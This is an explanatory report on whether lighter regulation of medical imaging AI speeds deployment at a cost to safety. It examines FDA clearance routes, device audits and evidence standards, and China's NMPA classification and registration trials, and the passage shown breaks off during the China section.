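# Does lighter regulation of medical imaging AI speed deployment at the cost of safety? The record in China, the United States and the European Union

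## Imaging AI, its regulators and the meaning of lighter regulation

Imaging AI is software, usually a trained neural network, that finds, measures, ranks or describes something in a medical image such as an X-ray, a CT scan or a mammogram. The United States, China and the European Union all regulate it as a medical device, so a company needs legal permission before selling it. This permission is called clearance or approval in the United States, registration in China and the CE mark in the European Union. Authorization here means any of these. It is separate from deployment, which means use on patients in hospitals and clinics.

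A common view is that asking less of makers before sale gets medical imaging AI into use sooner but harms patients. Both claims came up in a recent US dispute. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, a radiology AI company, petitioned the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, to drop review before sale for some products from makers with a track record. *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*, in Radiology Business, quotes the company's complaint that the US pathway was "impeding access" to the technology's benefits and had left the country behind its competitors. FDA refused in April 2026, citing variable device performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review.

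### What the software does and who acts on it

The LungIMPACT trial in England shows two of the main tasks that imaging AI can do on the same chest X-ray, detection and triage. From July 2023 to December 2024, five hospital groups in the National Health Service ran adult chest X-rays requested in primary care through qXR, a product of the Indian company Qure.ai. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. For detection, the software looked for 29 types of abnormality and sent a marked-up image to the hospital's archive, and a person decided what the marks showed. For triage, on randomly chosen days, it also sent a notice to the reading list so that staff could read suspicious X-rays first, which changed only the order of the queue. A radiologist or a specially trained radiographer still wrote every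 report, and clinicians still decided who went on to a CT scan.

The other two tasks are diagnosis and measurement. Diagnosis software characterizes a spot that someone has already found on a CT scan, for instance by scoring how likely it is to be cancer. Measurement software calculates the diameter and volume of a lung nodule and, when there is an earlier scan, how much it has grown. Many products do several of these tasks. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 lung nodule products on the European market in January 2025. Of these, 14 detected and measured solid nodules, 12 assessed growth and 9 estimated cancer risk.

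US law separates the tasks more sharply. FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) defines computer-aided detection (CADe) as software that directs a clinician's attention to parts of an image. The definition excludes triage and diagnostic advice. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Software for Lesions Suspicious for Cancer* (2020) defines computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) as software that characterizes a lesion but leaves decisions about the patient to the clinician. Computer-aided triage (CADt) notifies clinicians that an urgent image is waiting, but under FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), it may not mark the image or remove any case from the queue. Measurement software that learns from data and changes according to a preset plan has had its own rule since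 June 2026.

Errors in the software reach the patient only through a clinician, who may catch or accept them, and who may also dismiss a correct warning. In LungIMPACT, 53 of the 558 people diagnosed with lung cancer had an X-ray that the software marked as abnormal but a human reader reported as normal. Their median wait for a diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both found an abnormality. In some of those 53 cases, the software may have marked an abnormality other than the cancer, so 53 is not a count of correct cancer warnings that radiologists dismissed.

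### Sensitivity, specificity and false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Measuring either requires a way to establish who had the disease. For example, in Taiwan's national breast screening programme, *Performance measures of 8,169,869 examinations in the National Breast Cancer Screening Program* counts a cancer as missed when a woman with a negative mammogram is diagnosed within the next 12 months.

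Patients and doctors usually want the answer to a different question: given a flag, how likely is the disease? That is the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Among 1,000 people who come for screening, 5 might have cancer. This rate is realistic for breast screening, since *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* gives a US median of 4.4 cancers found per 1,000 examinations. Software with a sensitivity of 80% would flag 4 of the 5. If its specificity is 96%, it would also flag 4% of the 995 people without cancer, which is about 40. So about 44 people would be flagged and 4 of them would have cancer, a positive predictive value of 9%.

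If specificity falls to 90%, the software still finds the same 4 cancers, but false alarms rise from 40 to about 100 and the predictive value falls below 4%. That six-point drop, which looks minor on a data sheet, sends about 60 more healthy people for further tests. Makers can also make this trade-off deliberately, by lowering the score at which the software raises a flag. If a lower threshold also caught the fifth cancer, at 90% specificity, finding that one cancer would mean about 60 extra false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the follow-up tests do to people, which accuracy figures don't measure.

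The negative predictive value, the share of cleared people who are healthy, misleads in the opposite direction. In the 96% case the software clears 956 people, of whom 955 (99.9%) are healthy, but software that never flagged anyone would score 99.5%. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review from November 2026, makes this point about published results and advises against ruling out a significant finding on a negative AI result alone.

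LungIMPACT had a similar base rate, with lung cancer diagnosed after 0.6% of X-rays. The software's findings differed from the human report on at least one point for 28,261 X-rays, 30% of the total. Expert reviewers checked 26,505 of those and found nothing to act on in 21,511. Radiologists told the investigators that they could dismiss most false marks quickly, so these marks may take up less working time than their number suggests.

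### What each kind of study can reveal

*Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) uses a six-level hierarchy of evidence for imaging AI. The levels, in order, are technical feasibility, the software's accuracy on its own, and its effects on the radiologist's diagnosis, on treatment, on the patient's health and on costs to society. Each level calls for a different sort of study.

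The cheapest kind of study tests the software on stored images with known diagnoses. It can cover thousands of cases and show how accuracy varies with the scanner or the patient's age, but it can't show how radiologists use the output. Investigators also often include extra diseased cases, so the share of flags that are correct is a poor guide to performance in the clinic, where disease is rare. *Adoption of artificial intelligence in breast imaging* describes the result as a "snapshot" of possible performance.

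In a reader study, clinicians read a fixed set of images with and without the software, and investigators compare their accuracy. The US rule for diagnosis software sets roughly this standard. As of June 2026, eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* requires makers to show that the device improves reader performance. Woznitza and colleagues describe one such study, on 2,568 chest X-rays. It used the area under the curve, the probability that a reader ranks a diseased case above a healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Radiologists scored 0.71 alone and 0.81 with the software, while the software alone scored 0.96. The readers evidently did not use much of its advice. A reader study can reveal this, but its readers have no patients waiting and their readings don't affect anyone's diagnosis.

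In a prospective accuracy study, investigators enroll patients as they arrive, run the software on their images and follow them to learn who was ill. The disease rate, image quality and number of false alarms are therefore those of real practice. The study does not show whether patients did better than they would have without the software.

Testing whether AI speeds diagnosis requires a comparison group, and a poor one can mislead. One English hospital trust saw the time from X-ray to CT fall from 6 days to 3.6 after introducing AI, but it had also reorganized the whole pathway. LungIMPACT avoided this problem by randomizing the days on which AI triage was on. The median time to a written report was 34 hours with triage and 47 without. The median time to CT was 53 days in both groups, and the time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with triage and 46 without, a difference that could easily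 be due to chance. Woznitza and colleagues suspect that hospitals lacked the capacity to report at once and book the next test. In an earlier study by the same team, radiographers read X-rays immediately and sent patients straight to CT, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. An important limit of LungIMPACT is that the software's marks were visible in both groups, so the trial tested the effect of prioritizing X-rays, not the use of AI as such.

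The top level of the ladder covers patient outcomes, meaning survival, illness and quality of life. Studies at this level differ from those below more in what they measure than in their design. LungIMPACT, for example, was randomized and found no difference in the stage of cancers at diagnosis, but it did not report whether patients lived longer. *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* assigns questions about patient outcomes to randomized trials and to cohort studies, which follow groups over time without random assignment.

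Most published evidence goes no further than accuracy. Of 173 CE-marked products that Antonissen and colleagues listed in March 2023, 34% had no peer-reviewed paper. Among the 421 papers they added to an earlier review, 24% went beyond accuracy and 16% were prospective. For the 16 lung nodule products, a later search by the same group found 60 studies, of which 4 were prospective, 1 examined treatment decisions and none examined patient outcomes. European makers must submit clinical evidence that the public never sees, so these figures cover what a hospital can check for itself and may understate what exists.

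### What lighter, faster and safer can mean

The three jurisdictions divide the work of review differently.

| Jurisdiction | Who reviews | Main route for imaging AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | FDA, a federal agency | 510(k) clearance: the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale |
| China | National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), for the highest risk class | Registration, usually with a clinical trial |
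| European Union | Notified bodies, public or private organizations that national authorities designate | CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) |

"Lighter" could refer to at least five features of a regulatory system. One is the risk class, the legal category that sets how much scrutiny a device gets. FDA (2025) describes three in the United States: Class I needs only general controls, Class II adds special controls written for the device type, and Class III normally requires premarket approval. Class numbers aren't equivalent across countries, and even within Europe, Antonissen and colleagues found lung nodule software with much the same functions in Classes I, IIa and IIb, partly because some certificates dated from the older, looser directive.

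A device's risk class can change without a matching change in the evidence a regulator requires. When FDA moved detection software from Class III to Class II in 2020, 510(k) review replaced premarket approval, but the new rule requires makers to prove that the software improves reader performance. Monitoring after sale stayed as thin as before. A commenter asked FDA to make the collection of performance data after sale a condition of the change. FDA declined, noting that it had required no such studies in nearly 20 years of Class III regulation and had received no reports of harm or malfunction for these devices in the previous ten years.

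Harrison.ai's petition offered more monitoring in exchange for less review. In *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026), the American College of Radiology, the radiologists' professional body, relayed its members' worry that responsibility would shift from the regulator and the maker to hospitals, which get no dedicated payment for checking software. Lighter regulation of makers could therefore increase the burden on small clinics. The college also suggested that if only fully qualified readers used the exempt devices, FDA could consider accepting the software's standalone accuracy in place of reader studies, which would lower the evidence required by one level.

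The remaining two features are who does the reviewing and what happens when the software changes. A maker may retrain a neural network many times a year, so a regime that requires a new application for each version will slow it down even if the first authorization was easy. In the United States, FDA can authorize a set of future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan* requires the maker to document the planned changes and how it will validate them, and to tell users how it will inform them of each one. Chinese guidance separates major from minor updates, according to the comparison of the three systems in *Artificial intelligence-enabled healthcare access and user experience* (Tang, Li and Wang, 2026).

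Speed also has several meanings. Time to authorization may be counted from the application or from the start of the studies behind it, and the second measure can be far longer where a regulator asks for a clinical trial. The number of authorized products depends on the size of the market and the counting rule as well as the law. Use in hospitals can lag behind both. Antonissen and colleagues attribute limited adoption to privacy concerns, awkward integration with hospital systems, unclear financial return and, above all, doubt about clinical value. A regulator that asks for less evidence does not remove that doubt. For products already in use, the pace of updates also matters.

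The safety risks FDA lists for diagnosis software include false negatives, which delay treatment; false positives, which can lead to needless biopsies and treatment; outright failure; and use on the wrong patients or with an incompatible scanner. For triage software, FDA adds the risk that flagging one patient's scan delays the review of another's. Staff are much less likely to notice a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% than a program crash. At 5 cancers per 1,000 people, that fall means one more missed cancer for every 2,000 screened.

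The fourth loss, the one Harrison.ai stressed, is the benefit patients forgo while useful software waits for permission. This loss is real only if the software helps patients, and showing that requires evidence from the upper rungs. The trial provides no evidence that a regulator would have delayed anyone's cancer diagnosis by withholding qXR's triage function from the five English hospital groups.

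### The claim as a chain of links

Taken apart in this way, the claim that lighter regulation buys speed at the cost of safety needs all of the following to be true:

1. Lighter rules before sale shorten the time to authorization or increase the number of authorized products.
2. Hospitals then use the software sooner, or on more patients.
3. Lighter rules also let through software that performs worse in ordinary use than stricter rules would have allowed.
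4. Clinicians fail to correct enough of the extra errors, so patients come to harm.
5. Surveillance after sale does not find and fix the problem early.
6. The harm outweighs whatever patients gained from having the software sooner.

The claim that lighter regulation speeds deployment depends on the first two links, and the claim that it reduces safety depends on the rest. Any link can fail while the others hold. For example, a regulator might authorize hundreds of products that hospitals hardly use, which would neither speed deployment much nor cause much harm. The fifth link is the hardest to test, because injury reports would be scarce both if the software were safe and if nobody traced its misses back to it.

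## The United States: clearance by comparison with an earlier device

Nearly all imaging AI on sale in the United States came through 510(k) clearance, which requires a product to be substantially equivalent to an earlier device, called the predicate. The product must have the same intended use as the predicate, and its technology must either be the same or raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

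Makers want this comparison because, by law, a new device that FDA has not yet classified starts in Class III and needs premarket approval, however small its risk (FDA, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging*, Federal Register, 2026). If FDA finds the device substantially equivalent to a Class II predicate, the device goes into Class II instead.

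### One product from application to clearance

Transpara, a program for reading mammograms from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, went through these steps in 2018. It marks suspicious spots, scores a spot when the radiologist asks, and grades the whole examination from 1 to 10. The FDA received the application on June 27, 2018, according to its database.

ScreenPoint chose OsteoDetect, an Imagen Technologies program that looks for wrist fractures on X-rays, as its predicate. In its public summary, which the consultancy Innolitics republishes, ScreenPoint acknowledged that the two programs looked for different findings, on different images, in different patients. It argued that this raised no new questions because both programs help a clinician locate and characterize an abnormality during reading and neither replaces the clinician's judgment, and FDA agreed. Because accuracy on wrist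 fractures does not indicate accuracy on breast cancer, the predicate mainly served to place ScreenPoint's program in a legal category.

The special controls for that category set the evidence requirements. For software that both detects and diagnoses, the maker has to describe the algorithm, test the software alone on cases that represent the intended patients, and show that the intended readers do better with it than without it. The labeling has to cover the test results and the situations in which the software may fail.

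ScreenPoint first tested the software alone on mammograms from several European countries and four brands of machine. It found 94.1% of malignant calcifications (small calcium deposits) and 72.0% of malignant soft-tissue lesions. Then 14 US radiologists each read 240 stored mammograms twice, once with the software and once without, at least a month apart. Their average area under the curve was 0.866 without the software and 0.886 with it, and 12 of the 14 did better with it. Reading took about as long either way. Of the 240 women, 100 had cancer, so the study could not show how many false alarms a clinic should expect.

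FDA can put an application on hold while it waits for the maker to answer questions. This probably happened to ScreenPoint, because FDA's clearance letter refers to a submission dated October 17, nearly four months after the first. FDA issued the letter on November 21, 147 days after it received the application. The letter allowed ScreenPoint to sell the program, subject to the general rules on registration, manufacturing quality and reporting of harm.

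That was a typical wait. FDA says it usually decides within 90 days, but it counts only its own review days. The median time from submission to clearance for AI devices in 2025 was 142 calendar days, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Three later versions of Transpara took 104, 112 and 86 days, according to records at 510k Database, Innolitics and FDA. None of these figures includes the time a maker spends collecting images and running a reader study before it applies.

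### De Novo and premarket approval

OsteoDetect had come to market earlier in 2018 by the De Novo route, which is for devices of low to moderate risk that have no suitable predicate. The applicant has to show that the device is safe and effective without relying on a comparison, and FDA then writes the special controls for the new type. The law gives FDA 120 days to decide, while the agency's own goal is 150 review days. Caption Health applied in September 2022 for a program that uses heart ultrasound to estimate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat, and FDA granted the request 149 days later.

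A De Novo decision matters most to later companies, because the newly classified device can serve as a predicate and they then need only a 510(k). FDA presents this as a benefit. Its Federal Register order on Caption Health's program refers to improving patients' access "in part by reducing regulatory burdens". Within months, ScreenPoint used the route that OsteoDetect had opened, for a different part of the body. More recently, Innolitics' *April 2026* (2026) traces the 510(k) for 3Shape's TRIOS Dx, which analyzes scans of the mouth for tooth decay and other conditions, to an earlier De Novo for a product called Dental Monitoring. Later companies must still meet the special controls set by the De Novo decision.

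Class III devices need premarket approval. The maker must supply clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness and cannot rely on a predicate, and later changes generally need a supplement that FDA also reviews. Mammography detection software was in this class until 2020, but few AI devices use this route now. Lenz (2025), in *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, found 1,195 510(k) clearances, 36 De Novo decisions and 16 premarket approvals among the 1,247 entries on FDA's list of AI-enabled devices.

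### What happens to evidence along a chain of predicates

A cleared device can become a predicate, and makers often cite their own previous version. When ScreenPoint applied to sell Transpara 1.7.0, which the FDA cleared on June 2, 2021, it compared the program with Transpara 1.6.0. The summary on Innolitics contains no reader study. ScreenPoint ran both versions on 9,122 stored examinations from seven EU countries and the United States. The comparison excluded one type of scan that the old version didn't support. The area under the curve rose from 0.929 to 0.949 on ordinary mammograms and from 0.917 to 0.931 on three-dimensional ones.

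Between 2018 and 2021 the test set became far larger and more varied, which makes the estimate of the software's own accuracy more reliable. But the claim that radiologists read better with the software now rested on tests of earlier versions. That inference is reasonable, since radiologists helped by a weaker program should gain at least as much from a stronger one. It isn't certain, because the radiologists in the qXR reader study took up only part of what the software offered. With each further clearance by comparison, the version on sale may differ a little more from the last one tested with human readers.

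Critics of the 510(k) route worry about chains that start from a weaker predicate than this one. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) argues that gaps in evidence pass from predicate to successor, because many predicates never had rigorous clinical testing. *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* (Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues) cites an analysis in which as many as a third of the predicates contained no AI. US rules also let a maker cite a predicate that its manufacturer has voluntarily recalled (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*).

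Special controls are the main protection against this, but how well they protect depends on the device type. Manufacturers of detection and diagnosis software must show that it benefits readers. For Caption Health's device type, software that measures, the controls require evidence of standalone accuracy on independent data, with enough cases from important subgroups, but include no requirement about readers. Two products can therefore receive the same kind of clearance on very different evidence.

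### Changes that FDA authorizes in advance

FDA reviews devices on the assumption that they will stay largely the same afterward, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) observes. ScreenPoint's 2021 application covered two ordinary improvements, a more accurate algorithm and support for one more brand of scanner, and still took 112 days.

A 2022 law lets makers include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in the original application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan contain a description of the specific changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and update users' copies.

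The order on Caption Health's program, effective June 17, 2026, makes such a plan part of the definition of the device type. FDA names two risks that the plan creates. A planned change could make the measurements inaccurate, and users who don't understand what has changed could misuse the software. The maker must therefore identify the risks of its planned changes and how it will reduce them, as well as document the changes and tell users about them. The labeling must include a version history and a summary of current performance.

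Under the plan, FDA reviews the method before the new version exists. The maker then runs the tests and decides whether the version has passed. Updates arrive sooner, and FDA does not have to review the test results first. A maker that wants to add something the plan does not cover must file a new submission. Uptake is still modest. IntuitionLabs reports that 30 of the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025, about 10%, had an authorized plan.

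### How many devices, and what the number counts

Most published totals come from FDA's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, which FDA warns against treating as complete. FDA says it finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries or by the device's classification, so the list can miss a product whose summary never mentions AI.

The fullest study of the list, by Kaiser Permanente radiologist Pouyan Golshani and colleagues, found 1,430 authorizations from 1995 to the end of 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Of these, 331 came in 2025, compared with fewer than two a year between 1995 and 2014. IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries after FDA's update of September 4, 2026. FDA's log, *CDRH New* (2026), confirms the date of that update but gives no total.

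| Decisions up to | Entries | By 510(k) | Radiology panel | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 31, 2024 | 903 | 877 | 692 (77%) | Windecker and colleagues |
| List as updated July 10, 2025 | 1,247 | 1,195 | 956 (77%) | Lenz |
| December 5, 2025 | 1,357 | not given | 1,059 (78%) | Abulibdeh and colleagues |
| December 2025 | 1,430 | 1,376 | 1,094 (77%) | Golshani and colleagues, in AuntMinnie |
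| June 29, 2026 | 1,614 | not given | not given | IntuitionLabs |

The total for a given date varies between versions because FDA adds some older decisions to the list later. The list held 691 devices on October 19, 2023, but the September 2026 version contains 807 decisions made by that day. Part of the apparent growth between two versions therefore comes from older decisions.

The list also counts authorizations rather than products. ScreenPoint had seven 510(k) clearances between 2018 and 2024, according to the 510k Database. If makers put more of their updates into change control plans, the list will grow more slowly even if the software changes just as fast.

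Radiology's share, about three quarters in every count, covers all devices whose review was led by the FDA's radiology panel, and many of these don't look for disease. According to Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, about 81% of the 211 devices that the FDA added in July 2025 were radiology software, and the most common type was automated image processing, with 58 clearances. About a quarter of the devices that Windecker and colleagues examined, across all specialties, were hardware with software inside. The number of programs that help a radiologist decide whether a patient is ill is well below 1,094.

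### Two audits of the public evidence

Windecker and colleagues reviewed FDA's public documents for all 903 devices on the list at the end of August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%), stated that there had been none for 218, and didn't mention one either way for 180. Among the 505, only 12 studies were randomized, 41 were prospective without randomization, and 193 used existing data. The design was missing for the other 259. Fewer than a third gave results by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age.

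These figures depend on what counts as a clinical study. ScreenPoint listed its test of Transpara 1.7.0 on 9,122 examinations under non-clinical performance, so a reader who went by the headings would record no clinical study for that device. Some of the 218 devices may also have had large tests on real patients' images.

Abulibdeh and colleagues checked whether 1,357 devices authorized up to December 5, 2025 had been tested on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. Of these, 12 had posted results, 12 had a peer-reviewed publication, and 3 had a primary outcome that matters to patients. In radiology, 3 of 1,059 devices had a linked trial.

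The title of their paper turns this into a claim that only three devices were ever tested on patient outcomes, which the method can't establish. The researchers extracted registration numbers from FDA's 510(k) summaries and looked them up on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry. They also searched the medical literature for device and company names together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". But the maker prepares the 510(k) summary before clearance, so it can't include a trial that starts afterwards and may omit one that is still running.

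The large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, known as MASAI, is a good test because it used Transpara 1.7.0, which FDA cleared seven weeks after enrollment began. The trial has a ClinicalTrials.gov number and enrolled women from April 12, 2021 to December 7, 2022, according to *Screening performance and characteristics*, one of its published reports. The 510(k) summary for that version contains no trial number. The audit's tables also record no trial conducted in a single country outside the United States, and MASAI recruited at four sites in southwest Sweden. A trial of more than 105,000 women is thus almost certainly missing from the 34, although Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an early report from it in their introduction.

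Adding MASAI would raise the count by one but might not change the figure of three, because the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which the audit's definition of a patient-centered outcome doesn't clearly include. The larger problem is that the same gap would exclude any trial that began after clearance, when hospitals are most likely to run one. The researchers acknowledge that they may also have missed studies that makers kept private, unregistered studies, and trials in summaries they couldn't open.

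Still, the audit's method is unlikely to explain the shortage of outcome evidence. Antonissen and colleagues searched the literature directly for lung nodule software and found no study of patient outcomes. The audit's figure of 3 in 1,357 is best taken as a minimum, but the true number is probably still small.

### FDA's case that its review has substance

FDA states on the page for its list that every device listed has had a "focused review" of overall safety and effectiveness, including whether the studies suited the device's intended use. It adds that the public summaries leave out most of what a maker may submit. If so, the audits measure how much evidence makers and FDA publish, and FDA may have seen evidence that isn't in the public record.

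FDA's best evidence that its review is demanding came in its April 2026 letter refusing Harrison.ai's petition. The agency looked at every 510(k) it had cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that FDA had put each one on hold at some point, partly over the methods or results of performance testing. Many of the makers already had a similar product on the market. This makes it hard to call 510(k) review a formality, at least for this kind of software.

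The 100% hold rate is limited evidence of safety. It covers a single product code and doesn't show how often a hold led the maker to change the software, run a new study or just explain an old one better. Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* took the same figure as a sign that FDA's expectations of evidence need another look. The rate is consistent with both readings, and we can't choose between them without knowing what the reviewers found. Their exchanges with the makers are not public.

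The unpublished files probably contain some of the evidence that Windecker and colleagues found missing, since the special controls require accuracy tests and subgroup analyses that many summaries barely describe. The files are much less likely to contain the missing evidence on patient outcomes, because the controls for detection and diagnosis software don't require outcome trials, and a maker with a good result from one would have a strong commercial reason to publish it.

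## China: high-risk classification and registration trials

In the United States, software that marks nodules on a lung CT scan is usually placed in Class II based on comparison with an earlier product. In China the same software goes into Class III, the highest risk class, and its maker normally runs a clinical trial before the national regulator, NMPA, will register it.

### How the NMPA assigns a class

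NMPA published its principles for classifying AI software in July 2021. *AI Medical Devices and SaMDs* (Xu and Li, 2021) summarizes the two tests, which are how mature the algorithm is and whether the software helps doctors make decisions. Maturity is low if no such product is on the market yet or if its safety and effectiveness are unproven. Low-maturity software goes into Class III if it helps doctors make decisions and into Class II if it doesn't. If the algorithm is mature, the maker looks up the class in NMPA's general device catalogue. *Regulatory Frameworks for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software in China* (Han, Ceross and Bergmann, 2024) adds that a maker can discuss maturity with NMPA before applying.

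NMPA's 2023 guideline on the clinical evaluation of detection software, *人工智能辅助检测医疗器械（软件）临床评价注册审查指导原则*, counts triage, detection, diagnosis and treatment planning as decision support. Marking a suspicious area for a doctor to check is enough to qualify. Measuring a lesion, outlining normal anatomy and comparing two scans don't count. NMPA's earlier review points for deep-learning software, *深度学习辅助决策医疗器械软件审评要点*, also exclude image reconstruction and image-quality improvement. A program that both marks nodules and measures them is in Class III because of the marking.

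The boundary is less clear for software that calculates a number on which treatment depends. Han and colleagues give the registration number of a program that estimates blood flow in the coronary arteries from CT scans as 20213210270. The digits mean that NMPA first registered it in 2021 as Class III software (category 21). Like measurement software, the program calculates a value, but it is presumably in the top class because the result helps a doctor decide whether to treat a narrowed artery.

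A Chinese risk class partly reflects how new a technology is, because maturity is one of the tests. A type of software can move to a lower class as experience with it accumulates, much as mammography detection software did in the United States in 2020.

### Who reviews, and the special channels

*医疗器械注册与备案管理办法* (2021), issued by NMPA's parent body, 国家市场监督管理总局, sets the basic registration rules. Provincial regulators review domestic Class II devices, while NMPA's Center for Medical Device Evaluation reviews imported Class II devices and all Class III devices.

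The technical review of a Class III application may take up to 90 working days, compared with 60 for Class II. If the reviewers ask for more material, the maker has a year to supply it, and the reviewers then get another 60 working days. These limits exclude the maker's time, factory inspections and consultations with outside experts, so they are a poor guide to the total wait. Han and colleagues put the whole process at about 18 months without a clinical trial and 36 months or more with one. The US median of 142 days can't be compared with these figures because it counts only from submission, after the maker has finished its studies.

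There are three special channels:

- The innovation channel is for devices that work on a principle new to China, are technically ahead of others internationally and have clear clinical value. The maker must also hold rights to a Chinese patent on the core technology, or have a published application that a search has found to be novel. It gets a named contact at the regulator and can discuss trial design and interim results before it applies.
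- The priority channel is for devices that meet particular needs, such as cancer, rare diseases or children's medicine, and for products of national research programmes. These applications move ahead in the queue.
- The emergency channel is for public health emergencies. Product testing, factory inspection and technical review run at the same time.

None of these channels by itself reduces the evidence a maker must supply. Under the regulation, only conditional approval does, and it covers urgently needed devices, such as those for life-threatening diseases that have no treatment. The certificate then lists the studies the maker must finish after sales begin, with deadlines.

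Few AI devices have used these channels. Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Approval of AI-Based Medical Devices in China From 2020 to 2025*, found 19 innovation, 2 priority and 2 emergency approvals among 123 Class III devices. The innovation channel is selective for devices of all kinds. In 2025, NMPA received 457 applications and admitted 104 (GMT8 Press, *National Medical Products Administration*, 2026).

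State backing does not guarantee speed either. In 2021 NMPA and the industry ministry launched a programme to develop AI devices. A company in Kunming entered software that helps surgeons choose the first coil for a brain aneurysm. The company was named a winner in September 2024, but the software's Class III certificate was not reported until October 2026 (陈, 2026, *云南省首款人工智能医用软件获批*).

### How many devices China has registered

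Zhang and Yan searched a commercial database of Chinese registrations for terms such as "deep learning" and "neural network" and checked the results by hand. They found 154 AI devices registered from 2020, when China approved its first, to June 30, 2025. Of these, 106 were for radiology. The most common type was the lung nodule detector for CT, with 14 devices. Approvals rose every year, from 9 in 2020 to 45 in 2024, but there were only 20 in the first half of 2025.

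FDA's list had 1,247 entries when the agency updated it ten days after Zhang and Yan's cutoff, about eight times China's total. The longer US history explains little of this difference, because the gap in yearly approvals is about as wide, with 331 in the United States in 2025 and 45 in China in 2024.

The rules and the mix of applicants probably each explain part of the gap. The FDA's list includes products from makers around the world, such as the Dutch company behind Transpara. Zhang and Yan trace all 154 Chinese registrations to manufacturers in Chinese cities, including three from Siemens. Either foreign companies rarely register imaging AI in China or the search missed imports. The registration regulation does add a step for foreign makers, who must normally show that their home country already allows the sale.

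By its own count, the regulator had approved more than 110 products by October 2025, according to 经济参考报's newspaper report *多款产品获市场准入 AI医疗器械商业化提速* (2026). This is compatible with Zhang and Yan's earlier, higher total of 123 Class III devices, because the regulator's figure covers only standalone Class III software based on deep learning. Zhang and Yan also included AI built into machines and counted major changes to existing products, such as a new AI function, as separate approvals. Approvals continued in 2026, with certificates for software that triages stomach lesions during endoscopy and for the first program to read nuclear medicine scans of the chest. By July 2026 one company, United Imaging Intelligence, held 20 Class III certificates.

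Some reviews, such as *Artificial intelligence in Chinese healthcare* (Wang, 2025), still describe every AI product in China as Class III, in contrast to the United States, where 96% of devices are in Class II. This was true before the 2021 principles, when, according to Zhang and Yan, NMPA put any software with AI in Class III, but it has been wrong since at least 2022. Of the 154 devices, 31 are in Class II, and *北京市人工智能医疗器械生产质量管理规范检查指南*, a draft inspection guide from Beijing's regulator (北京市药品监督管理局), defines AI devices as including both classes. The mistake may come from an earlier study, cited by Wang, that counted 59 approvals by mid-2023, all in Class III. That study looked mainly at NMPA's own approvals, so it would have missed the Class II products that provinces approve.

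### What a registration trial involves

In Zhang and Yan's study, 116 of the 123 Class III devices (94%) went through a clinical trial. The other routes are comparison with a similar product already on sale and exemption from clinical evaluation.

| Clinical evidence | Class III (123) | Class II (31) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | 116 | 2 |
| Comparison with a similar product | 5 | 8 |
| Exempt | 2 | 21 |

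For most imaging software, the trials China requires do not involve enrolling and following patients, although the word "trial" suggests they do. The Chinese standard may therefore not be as far above the American one as it looks, even though Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 2.5% of devices in the United States to a registered trial.

Under its 2023 guideline, NMPA expects makers of detection software to compare doctors who use the software with doctors who don't. For scans that doctors read after the examination, such as CT, makers may use stored images from past patients, and NMPA suggests that they consider a reader study first, typically with four to six weeks between the readings with and without the software. FDA requires the same kind of study for such software, and the guideline's reference list includes FDA's guidance on it.

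The guideline gives a worked example of a lung nodule trial with 12 doctors. The trial has to show that the software improves both the area under the curve and the share of nodules that doctors find, with assumed gains of 0.05 and about 7 percentage points, respectively. It also has to show that specificity falls by no more than 10 percentage points. Allowing for dropouts, the trial needs scans from 228 patients, 62 with nodules and 166 without. That is about the size of ScreenPoint's 2018 US reader study.

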